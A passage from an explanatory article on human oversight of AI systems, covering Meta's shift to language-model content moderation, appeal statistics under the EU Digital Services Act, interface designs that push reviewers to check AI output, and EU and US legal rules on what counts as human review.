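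On 17 October, during a national day of action, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes. A Meta spokesperson first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security software had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly acted against the account. The mistake is therefore little evidence about the language models that now review posts. But it shows that even a quick correction can come too late, because the organisers lost the use of their account when the day of action was at its height.

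### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta told the Guardian that its new systems make, on average, "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more violations. Meta did not define a mistake in the statement, and the 13% figure depends on that definition.

Suppose people review 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. They find 800 of the violations and wrongly remove 200 acceptable posts. A model that finds 10% more violations would find 880. The table shows how many acceptable posts the model would remove under three definitions of "13% fewer mistakes".

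| Reviewer and definition | Violations found | Violations missed | Acceptable posts removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Model: 13% fewer wrong removals | 880 | 120 | 174 |
| Model: share of removals that are wrong is 13% lower | 880 | 120 | 185 |
| Model: 13% fewer errors of both kinds combined | 880 | 120 | 228 |

If Meta combined both kinds of error, the model could be wrongly removing more posts than people did. But the phrase "when enforcing" suggests that Meta counted only wrong removals, in which case the model is better at both tasks.

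An average can also hide large differences between languages. If 90% of human reviewers' mistakes were in widely spoken languages and the model made 20% fewer there, it could make 50% more mistakes in all other languages and still make 13% fewer overall.

Someone also has to decide which answers are correct, and at Pinterest policy experts do this by labeling a set of posts. Dobi and colleagues found that their model came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy on such posts. They also found that the majority verdict of three people differs measurably from one person's. A model might therefore be more accurate than a single hurried contractor but less accurate than three people, or than one person with more time.

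*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,500 videos for an advertising-safety company, treating professional reviewers' labels as the correct answers. A senior colleague checked a sample of the labels. If a reviewer's mistake goes unnoticed, a model that labels the video correctly is marked wrong. A model trained on reviewers' past decisions, as Meta's models are, may instead score well by repeating their mistakes.

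To judge Meta's claim, outsiders would need to know how it defines a mistake, how it established the right answers, and whether the people and the models judged the same posts. They would also need separate results for each language and type of violation, because a model that makes fewer mistakes in total could still be worse if it misses more death threats.

### The case for keeping people in routine review

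EFF recommends that automated tools help human moderators rather than replace them. Software would flag and rank posts, while people would interpret context, handle sensitive cases and improve the system. EFF also wants companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data and in conflict zones.

Meta's record is one reason to test AI moderation systems in each language before trusting a worldwide average. EFF cites a leaked document showing that software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That software was much older than today's language models, which Meta says can keep up with slang, code words and subcultures, so the figure is poor evidence about the current systems.

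A more lasting objection concerns new uses of language. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, a 2026 paper on models that moderate from written rules, argues that "AI can only look backward" because models learn from past language. Taken literally, this goes too far, because if users turn a harmless word into an insult, the platform can add the new meaning to the model's instructions within minutes. But somebody has to notice the change first, and people who read such posts every day are the most likely to do so.

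According to heise online, Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. With fewer people doing routine review, a larger share of new human decisions will come from appeals, which are an unusual selection of cases. Gao and colleagues' retraining tests at Pinterest suggest that training on such a selection can make a model much worse.

However, following EFF's recommendation strictly would be very expensive. By Tonneau's estimates, reviewing most of the hateful tweets on Twitter would have taken thousands of moderators, and hate speech is only one kind of violation. In practice, many posts would get no decision at all if a model didn't make it.

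### Does a person plus an AI beat the better of the two?

One compromise is to let the AI suggest a decision and have a person make it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the human-AI combination did better.

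| What the researchers compared with a person and AI together | Hedges' g |
|---|---:|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

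AI generally helped people, but the combination was usually worse than whichever was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. But people who classified pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with help, which was better than either they or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

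Deciding whether a post breaks a rule is a choice between fixed options. If Meta's models are more accurate than its reviewers, letting the reviewers overrule them could well make moderation less accurate. This is the strongest statistical argument for Meta's plan, but it depends on a claim about accuracy that outsiders can't yet check.

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated it for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison used only 171 of the results, because most experiments had not measured the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of just 30 papers at each stage. Still, an almost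 entirely different set of studies produced the same pattern.

The pattern has exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with a language model's help outperformed the better of the two working alone by about 10%.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision on the same case. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways that might explain this. Appeals divide the work in a similar way. The human reviewer sees fewer cases and may get information the model didn't have. The father in San Francisco, for example, could have explained that a nurse had asked for the photos.

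### Who appeals and how often they win

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions. In two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, about half of them eligible (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The table shows the outcomes of the disputes in which its staff could see the disputed content.

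| Dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Platform left up content that someone had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

People who complain are not typical users. Belgium produced the most eligible disputes per person, and the Centre attributes a record month in March 2026 to strong engagement from user groups. About two-thirds of the reviewed disputes over content left online concerned hate speech. These figures partly reflect which groups organise and what they care about.

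In 7,378 cases, or 72% of its rulings, the Centre ruled for the user by default, without judging the content, because the platform did not provide the material. Counting these cases as reversals would raise the share of cases the platforms lost from 59% to 88%.

Another dispute body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the share was 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that such bodies are useful. They nevertheless report that rulings can have little effect. Meta's platforms handled the content in line with the outcome in only about 13% of cases, compared with almost 90% for TikTok.

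### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People are more likely to appeal when they think a platform has treated them unfairly, so appealed decisions include an unusually large share of mistakes. A 59% reversal rate on appeal therefore doesn't mean that platforms get 59% of all their decisions wrong.

Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 5%. If 20% of the people who wrongly lost a post appeal, and 1% of the other 9,500 do, reviewers receive 100 appeals from the first group and 95 from the second. If they decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 100 of the 195 appealed removals, or 51%.

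Now suppose that people lose faith in the appeals process and only 5% of those who wrongly lost a post appeal. Reviewers would reverse 25 of 120 decisions, or 21%. The platform would appear to have improved, although the software would be making as many mistakes as before and 475 people would have gone without a remedy instead of 400.

The person deciding the appeal can be wrong too. A reviewer who confirms every removal would produce a reversal rate of zero. A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, since the user may have supplied information nobody had at the time.

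Reversals can give a minimum estimate of errors. In the original example, 100 correct reversals show that at least 1% of the 10,000 removals were wrong. To find the other 400 mistakes, someone would have to check removals that nobody appealed.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) took this approach with Bluesky. Two researchers independently judged each post in the samples, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe and about 16% to be safe. They also judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts to be unsafe. These results rely on the researchers' own judgements, but they don't depend on who chose to complain.

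### Whether a person decides the appeal

An appeal is a human check only if a person decides it. Meta said in its March plan that people would keep a key role in some decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts. It did not mention appeals over individual posts. In June, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times story, stated that human reviewers usually handled users' appeals. When Meta defended its systems in November, it said that users could appeal but did not say who would decide those appeals.

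It is also unclear whether the half of review requests that language models had taken over included any appeals. Meta may find appeals easy to automate, because it already has models trained on people's appeal decisions. EFF wants human moderators to decide appeals, and EU law requires platforms to involve qualified staff in decisions on complaints.

Being able to request a review doesn't guarantee getting one. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) described a message telling users that Facebook could not review their report because of high volume. These were reports about other people's posts, not appeals, but the users could easily have assumed that somebody would read them.

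A model could consider the user's explanation and answer an appeal in seconds, whereas Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days. But a model similar to the one that removed the post is likely to repeat its mistakes. A platform could check for this by having people decide a random sample of the same appeals without seeing the model's answer.

Meta can provide fast human review when the stakes are high enough, but ordinary users don't have a court demanding it on their behalf. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally. Wallace reports that Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

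### Overseeing the whole system

The Brazilian case also shows the limits of reviewing decisions one at a time. The campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. A reviewer could find that Meta had wrongly restricted a particular post, but would have to compare many decisions to find out whether its systems treated one candidate worse. The court required Meta to explain how its AI tool handled content about each candidate. Prosecutors replied that Meta had not fully explained this, and that the errors varied by candidate.

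In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that platforms make far too many decisions for anyone to oversee them case by case, as a court does. She says most of the results follow from earlier choices, such as where to set a threshold, how many Arabic speakers to hire and which decisions to automate. She therefore wants regulators to concentrate on these choices, for example by requiring platforms to publish their moderation plans and report on whether they followed them.

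The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, which mainly decides individual cases, have moved in the same direction. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the potential benefits of the March plan but call for regular audits based on the systems' actual performance. They urge Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and want independent oversight whether people or AI make the decisions. They also offer the Board's services to do this work, so they have some stake in the recommendation.

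Appeals can help with this kind of oversight. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms look for patterns in rulings and use them to clarify a rule, adjust a threshold or improve training. For example, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed in which a platform had left up content reported as hate speech. Auditors could use that figure to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how much hate speech the platforms miss.

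One objection to Douek's approach is that a low average error rate doesn't help someone who has wrongly lost an account. A platform might reasonably tolerate an error rate of 1%, but each person affected may lose customers, friends or years of photographs. An individual appeal gives that person a decision on their own case. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the nipples were blurred as its rules required. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March. An audit might have revealed that Facebook was misapplying its nudity rule, but the auditors wouldn't have had to answer the photographer's complaint.

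## Designs meant to make people check

An appeal corrects a mistake after someone has lost a post or an account. Designers can also try to improve the first check by changing what reviewers see and what they must do before they approve something. Many of these designs add *friction*, a deliberate step that slows people down so they think before accepting.

Most of the designs either make errors easier to recognise or make reviewers try harder. A few give reviewers more time.

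### Judging first, or waiting for the suggestion

The screen could ask for the employee's own answer before it shows the AI's. The customer service employee who would have offered $40, but settled on $80 after seeing an AI draft offering $100, would type $40 first. On then seeing the draft, the employee would have to decide which figure is right. Errors are easier to recognise this way because the employee has an independent answer to compare with the AI's. A moderator could likewise choose "violation" or "no violation" before the model's score appears.

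The software can also delay the suggestion or show it only when reviewers click a button. Both designs give reviewers a chance to think before the suggestion influences them, but don't ensure that they do.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three designs with 199 online workers. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where *cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick judgement with a step such as a checklist or a pause. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. One group had no AI. Two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI's confidence was low. Of the other three groups, one decided first and could then revise its answer, one waited 30 seconds for the suggestion,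 and one clicked a button to see it.

Over-reliance, which here means following a wrong suggestion, was significantly lower with the forcing designs than with the two that showed everything at once. But people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better without AI.

They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't, so the reviewers least inclined to check may benefit least.

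A fixed delay can add a lot of time. In the earlier example of 13,950 flagged posts, a 30-second wait on each would add 116 hours and double the total, unless moderators used the wait to read the post. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes little time when the answer is yes or no. For an email, it would mean writing the whole reply, so it makes sense to ask only for the most important decision, such as the size of the refund.

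### Source links

A source link makes a summary easier to check. In a clinical note, for example, the doctor could click on a sentence to see the part of the transcript it came from. In the note about the painful knee, the doctor could see at once that the invented sentence "No swelling on examination" had no matching passage.

The patient's black stools would still be missing, because the note has no sentence about them to click on. To help with omissions, the software would have to highlight parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use. Much of that would be small talk, so the doctor would still have a lot to read.

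*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to one sentence in a transcript may make checking easy enough, but a link to a 40-page report probably won't. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, also warns that citations can leave people with a lot to read.

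People also have to open the links. Google users almost never clicked links in AI summaries, and some participants in the Dianping experiment trusted links that led nowhere. *VArify* cites a study in which even experts trusted wrong AI answers too much when the answers came with a helpful-looking diagram. A link can therefore make an error more convincing to someone who doesn't open it.

### Marking uncertain passages

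Software can also highlight words or sentences where the model's confidence is low, so that reviewers spend their limited time where an error seems most likely. This works only if the model's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. Sorting posts by score has the same weakness.

Suppose a batch of notes contains 30 errors, and a doctor who reads every line with equal care catches 15. Now suppose the software marks 20 of the errors as uncertain. The doctor catches 18 of those but reads the unmarked text less carefully and finds one of the other ten. The overall catch rate rises from 50% to 63%, but it falls from 50% to 10% for the errors the software left unmarked.

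Buçinca's experiment used a simpler version, a confidence percentage for the whole suggestion. It was one of the two ordinary designs that the forcing designs outperformed.

### Evidence for and against instead of a verdict

An AI that recommends an answer prompts the reviewer to judge whether that answer is acceptable. It could instead give the arguments for and against several answers and let the reviewer choose. This is meant to help people recognise errors by giving them alternatives to compare.

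*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on people reporting illegal content. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, such reports must explain why the content is illegal. The 450 participants, all in Germany, went through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of which broke German law. One of the illegal posts called refugees an infestation. Participants chose a legal category, gave their reasons and recommended an action.

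A third of the participants worked without AI. For another third, the AI highlighted one category and briefly justified it. The rest saw AI arguments for and against several categories, but the AI didn't select one. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts, and the researchers had set it up to be wrong about the other.

| | AI recommends a category | AI gives arguments for and against |
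|---|---:|---:|
| Right category when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right category when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped most when the wrong category was close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. They also helped when the wrong category was related but too broad. When it was irrelevant, such as forging data, people usually noticed the error without the arguments. Judging by the study's statistical models, the arguments gave little or no extra protection in those cases.

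The arguments also did not make people's responses more proportionate. When the AI favoured a category that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments chose a severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 81% of those who saw a recommendation. This difference could be due to chance.

The improvement from 46% to 74% is large, especially since the AI still gave the wrong category the stronger arguments. But only the recommending AI highlighted a category, so some of the benefit may have come from removing the highlight, which would take much less work than writing arguments for every option.

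Whether the design is worthwhile also depends on how often the AI is wrong, which was half the time in the experiment. If it were wrong 5% of the time, the figures in the table imply that over 1,000 reports the arguments would lead to 14 more right answers where the AI was wrong, about 45 fewer where it was right, and roughly eight more hours of work. On those figures, the arguments improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. However, the lower accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance, in which case the only drawback would be the extra time. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest using the arguments selectively, for example when the model is unsure or the user disagrees with it.

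People may also ignore arguments they don't like. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) asked 893 people to write notes adding context to political posts, as X users do in its Community Notes programme. GPT-4 then argued against each note, supported it or restated it, and the writers revised their notes. Another 1,354 people rated the notes for helpfulness.

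Writers used less of the feedback when it contained counterarguments. When they did use it, counterarguments were linked to the largest improvements, although supportive feedback did almost as well among Democratic raters. The writers decided how much feedback to use, so those who used more may simply have been more conscientious. Raters judged how helpful the notes seemed, not whether they were accurate.

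### Requiring a reason or an answer

A screen can require reviewers to write a reason before they approve or reject something. This is mainly meant to make them care more, because somebody may later read it. But if only rejections need a reason, reviewers can avoid writing one by approving.

Everyone in the illegal-content experiment had to give reasons, so the experiment can't show how much that requirement helps. But the requirement clearly wasn't enough by itself. When the AI recommended the wrong category, more than half the participants chose wrongly, even though they had to point to evidence and explain their choice. Trained raters didn't find the explanations measurably worse when the AI was wrong, and they found that neither kind of AI help improved the explanations. A manager therefore can't assume that a decision was right because the reason given for it is plausible.

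A specific question may work better than an empty box. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps behind it. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify unstated assumptions in the plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A control group answered no questions.

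Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better than asking one, or even worse. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chooses its safeguards by user satisfaction could pick a less effective one.

For the $100 refund, the question might be "What does this reply assume about our refund policy?" To answer it, the employee would need to look at the policy, which sets a $50 limit, whereas they could answer "Are you sure?" with just a click.

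### Checkpoints that take one click

A mandatory checkpoint is an approval step partway through a longer task: the software can't continue until a person approves the work so far.

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built such checkpoints into CoSLR, an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature. Researchers have to approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include and approve the final report. Each checkpoint takes a single confirmation.

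In October and November 2025, 63 people tried the tool for about 15 minutes and rated its usability well. When asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", 22 (35%) gave a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral and 19 reported low trust. People who expected to save more time tended to report more trust.

These answers describe attitudes, and some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the mandatory ones. The study didn't test whether the summaries were accurate or whether anyone approved a bad one. It does show that people can be willing to trust unchecked work even when a checkpoint is mandatory. Seventy percent of participants wanted more opportunities to step in by hand.

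Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort where an error would do the most damage. For example, researchers might have to open a cited paper or check particular claims against it before approving the final report.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can also put errors into the queue on purpose and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with software that adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Reviewers have a reason to stay alert because they know the queue contains some errors and somebody will notice if they miss them. They also get feedback if the screen shows them afterwards what they overlooked.

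Planting errors makes the catch rate take much less work to measure. In the customer service example, an auditor had to check about 1,000 drafts to find 30 mistakes. Planting 30 mistakes avoids that search. If the employee catches 20 of them, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between a half and four-fifths.

That estimate applies to real mistakes only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot. The absurd sentences Draft One can insert are far easier to notice than a police report's failure to mention a knife. Organisations could instead plant real errors, including omissions, collected from past audits, though reviewers may still learn to recognise them.

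The software must also intercept any planted error that a reviewer misses, or a patient could receive false advice. Reviewers also spend time correcting the planted errors, and may resent the deception if they weren't told about it. Neither Sekwenz's experiment nor the other friction studies described here planted errors in live work, so it is uncertain how much the method improves everyday checking.

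### Workload and the quality of the job

Limiting workload gives people time to check. A review tool could stop assigning posts after a daily quota, or slow down when a moderator's decisions become unusually fast. If moderators spent 45 seconds instead of 30 on each of the 13,950 flagged posts, they would need 174 hours instead of 116. The platform would have to hire more moderators or leave more posts unreviewed.

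Giving people extra time to check AI output doesn't make them want to check it. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. Most found the workload manageable, but they called the task boring and repetitive, and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also couldn't see whether their comments changed anything.

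About two months in, the researchers made six changes. Five added features to the tutors' screen, and one altered the assistant.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors pick conversations by length and other criteria | Seven of the eight valued the control |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors discuss a conversation with colleagues | It created "a sense of community" |
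| Feedback inbox | Showed tutors comments on their own reviews | They wanted feedback more often |
| New instructions for the assistant | Applied the tutors' common criticisms, once | The purpose became clearer, but they wanted continual changes |
| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | They used it little, sometimes to get advice on difficult cases |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about an AI mistake | It allowed more precise corrections, but students couldn't reply |

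The filter made the work more interesting, but it could also weaken oversight, because if tutors choose the conversations they find most stimulating, they may miss errors in the dull ones. Having them also review a random sample would reduce that risk.

The tutors also disagreed about what made a good answer from the assistant. One noticed criticising something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because somebody in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. Without that decision, it isn't clear what counts as an error, so nobody can calculate a catch rate. The study didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught or test a lower workload, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks.

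### A wrong dose, before and after

Suppose a patient with arthritis who is prescribed 15 mg of methotrexate once a week asks whether they can take it with food. The AI drafts a reply for the doctor that answers the question correctly but tells the patient to keep taking 15 mg once a day, which is seven times the prescribed amount. Taking methotrexate daily by mistake can be fatal. The doctor might miss the error because they are focused on the question about food and the number 15 looks familiar.

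| Part of the screen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | "Yes, you can take it with food. Keep taking 15 mg once a day." | "Yes, you can take it with food. Keep taking [dose and how often]." |
| Prescription | On another page | Beside the gap: "Methotrexate 15 mg, once a week", with the date |
| What the doctor does | Reads the draft | Fills in the gap, then sees the AI's version |
| If the two versions differ | No warning | The screen marks "once a week" and "once a day" |
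| Send button | Works immediately | Works once the doctor has settled the difference |

On the first screen, the doctor has to notice one wrong word in a reply that otherwise reads well. On the second screen, the doctor states the dose before seeing the AI's version and can check the nearby prescription in a few seconds. The second screen combines two kinds of help, but the doctor has to answer only one question.

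The software could compare the draft with the prescription and correct the mistake itself. That would be quicker, and a hospital should probably do it anyway, but it would fail if the record were out of date, for instance if the doctor had changed the dose by telephone. The doctor might remember the call, but someone in a hurry could copy the old prescription into the gap without thinking.

Neither screen helps people notice what the draft leaves out, such as a warning to report mouth ulcers, which can be a sign that the drug is harming the patient.

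### Does friction wear off?

One objection is that people will get used to any extra step. A doctor who thinks about the dose the first time the screen asks for it may fill it in automatically by the hundredth. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence of "alert fatigue" among physicians, and evidence that some forcing designs may have worsened automation bias. One possible explanation is that completing the step makes people feel they have already checked.

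Friction may also drive users away. Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that worked best, and a company that adds irritating steps may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a bigger problem for email software than for hospital record systems, which staff can't easily replace. Losing users is bad for oversight if they move to a tool without safeguards, but not if they switch off AI drafts and write their own replies, because they then have no AI drafts to check.

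Designers don't have to add friction to every message. Suppose a doctor answers 40 messages a day, two of which mention a dose, and filling in a gap left in the draft takes 20 seconds. This step takes 40 seconds a day if it appears only for doses, compared with more than 13 minutes if it appears in every message. Doctors are also less likely to get used to a step that they see rarely and that sometimes reveals a real problem.

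This argument is persuasive for risks that software can detect, such as drug doses, large payments and account suspensions. It is weaker when the danger is something the AI missed. In Biro's study, the draft about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis contained only general advice about stomach viruses, so a rule that flagged risky words in drafts would have missed it. The trigger would have to check the parent's message, independently of the model that wrote the draft.

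Selective friction is still the better choice, because constant friction slows people down more and gives them more practice at ignoring it. But the experiments that found less over-reliance tested people on unfamiliar screens, not after months of daily use. A hospital could test whether the benefit lasts by planting comparable dosing errors in the first month and again in the sixth. If doctors caught far fewer the second time, the extra step would have become a habit.

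## What the law counts as human review

The law may not treat a completed step as a check if, for example, a doctor filled in a dose out of habit. A human check can change an organisation's legal duties. A clinic in California must tell patients when AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. In the EU, a company needs a specific legal ground to let software alone close a driver's account, but not if a person genuinely makes the decision. Organisations therefore have a reason to describe a weak check as human review.

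Most of these rules cover only some of the three features. The table shows roughly how far each one extends, though courts have tested few of them on products like these.

| Rule | Replies | Summaries | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law on automated decisions | Rarely | If the summary largely settles a serious decision | If the effect is serious, such as losing an account used for work |
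| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | No | No | Complaints about decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Rarely | In some official and medical uses | Generally no |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Rarely | If published to inform the public | No |
| Ofcom's online safety codes (UK) | No | No | Yes |
| California's AB 3030 | Clinical messages to patients | Clinical summaries sent to patients | No |
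| California's SB 524 | No | Police reports | No |

### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions, which apply if a contract with the person requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

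Approving a decision with a quick click doesn't take it outside Article 22. According to guidelines that European regulators revised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human review.

The EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023). In that case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it gave only a broad outline and said that its clients made the actual decisions. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

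By the same reasoning, an AI summary that nearly always settled whether someone received social care might itself be an automated decision, even if an employee signed the letter. But the judgment concerned a numerical score based on personal data, so a court might not extend it to a summary. Frequent agreement with an AI system also doesn't by itself show that the system settled the outcome, since a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate system.

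The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with it, and Uber failed to do so at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. The company had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said software had raised the suspicion and two employees had then investigated and made the decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not adequately explain what the employees had contributed in three cases. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) reports the court's view that Uber had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver had been interviewed before losing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had been involved in that decision.

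In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for decisions made between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, or permanently removed them over low ratings. The fine also covered Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026).

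Closing the account of someone who earns a living on a video platform would affect them in much the same way. Deleting one comment probably wouldn't, although some lawyers argue that any removal has a legal effect because it enforces the user's contract with the platform. Even then, a platform could argue that the Digital Services Act authorises automated moderation, since the Act sets safeguards for it rather than banning it.

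The rule may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely solely on an automated decision even if a person could have made it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### Qualified staff for complaints

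The Digital Services Act requires human involvement when a user complains, but it doesn't require a person to review every post before a platform removes it. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and can't leave the decision entirely to software. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from this requirement.

It is unclear whether a person must read each complaint. The Act's introductory text refers to "human review where automated means are used", which suggests that a person reviews individual cases. But "supervision" could also mean that an employee monitors an AI system, decides the difficult complaints and checks a sample of the rest. Approving hundreds of AI decisions an hour without reading the complaints would hardly count as supervision. Requiring a person to read every complaint would eliminate much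 of the saving from automating appeals, while the broader interpretation might let Meta and other large platforms use AI for most appeals.

Platforms must tell users the reasons for a complaint decision and publish figures on complaints and reversals. The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. An auditor could ask how long staff spend on each complaint and how often they disagree with the software, but the Act sets no minimum for either.

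### Two kinds of human check in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, mainly those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit, public benefits and policing, or as safety components of regulated products. The developer must design the system so that an overseer can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act names), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

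The developer must document these measures and show that the system complies before selling it. A system that only lets the overseer approve its output would fail. But Article 14 mainly concerns what an overseer can do, so a well-designed system could pass even if somebody later clicked through its output without reading it. Legislators can require a check of each result, as they did in the stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Under that rule, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

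Email assistants and content moderation systems are generally not high-risk. A summary could be part of a high-risk system if a public authority used it to assess someone's right to benefits, or if it came from certain medical devices. Even for a listed use, a tool that only does preparatory work may be exempt, unless it profiles people. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

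Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this. They don't have to if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

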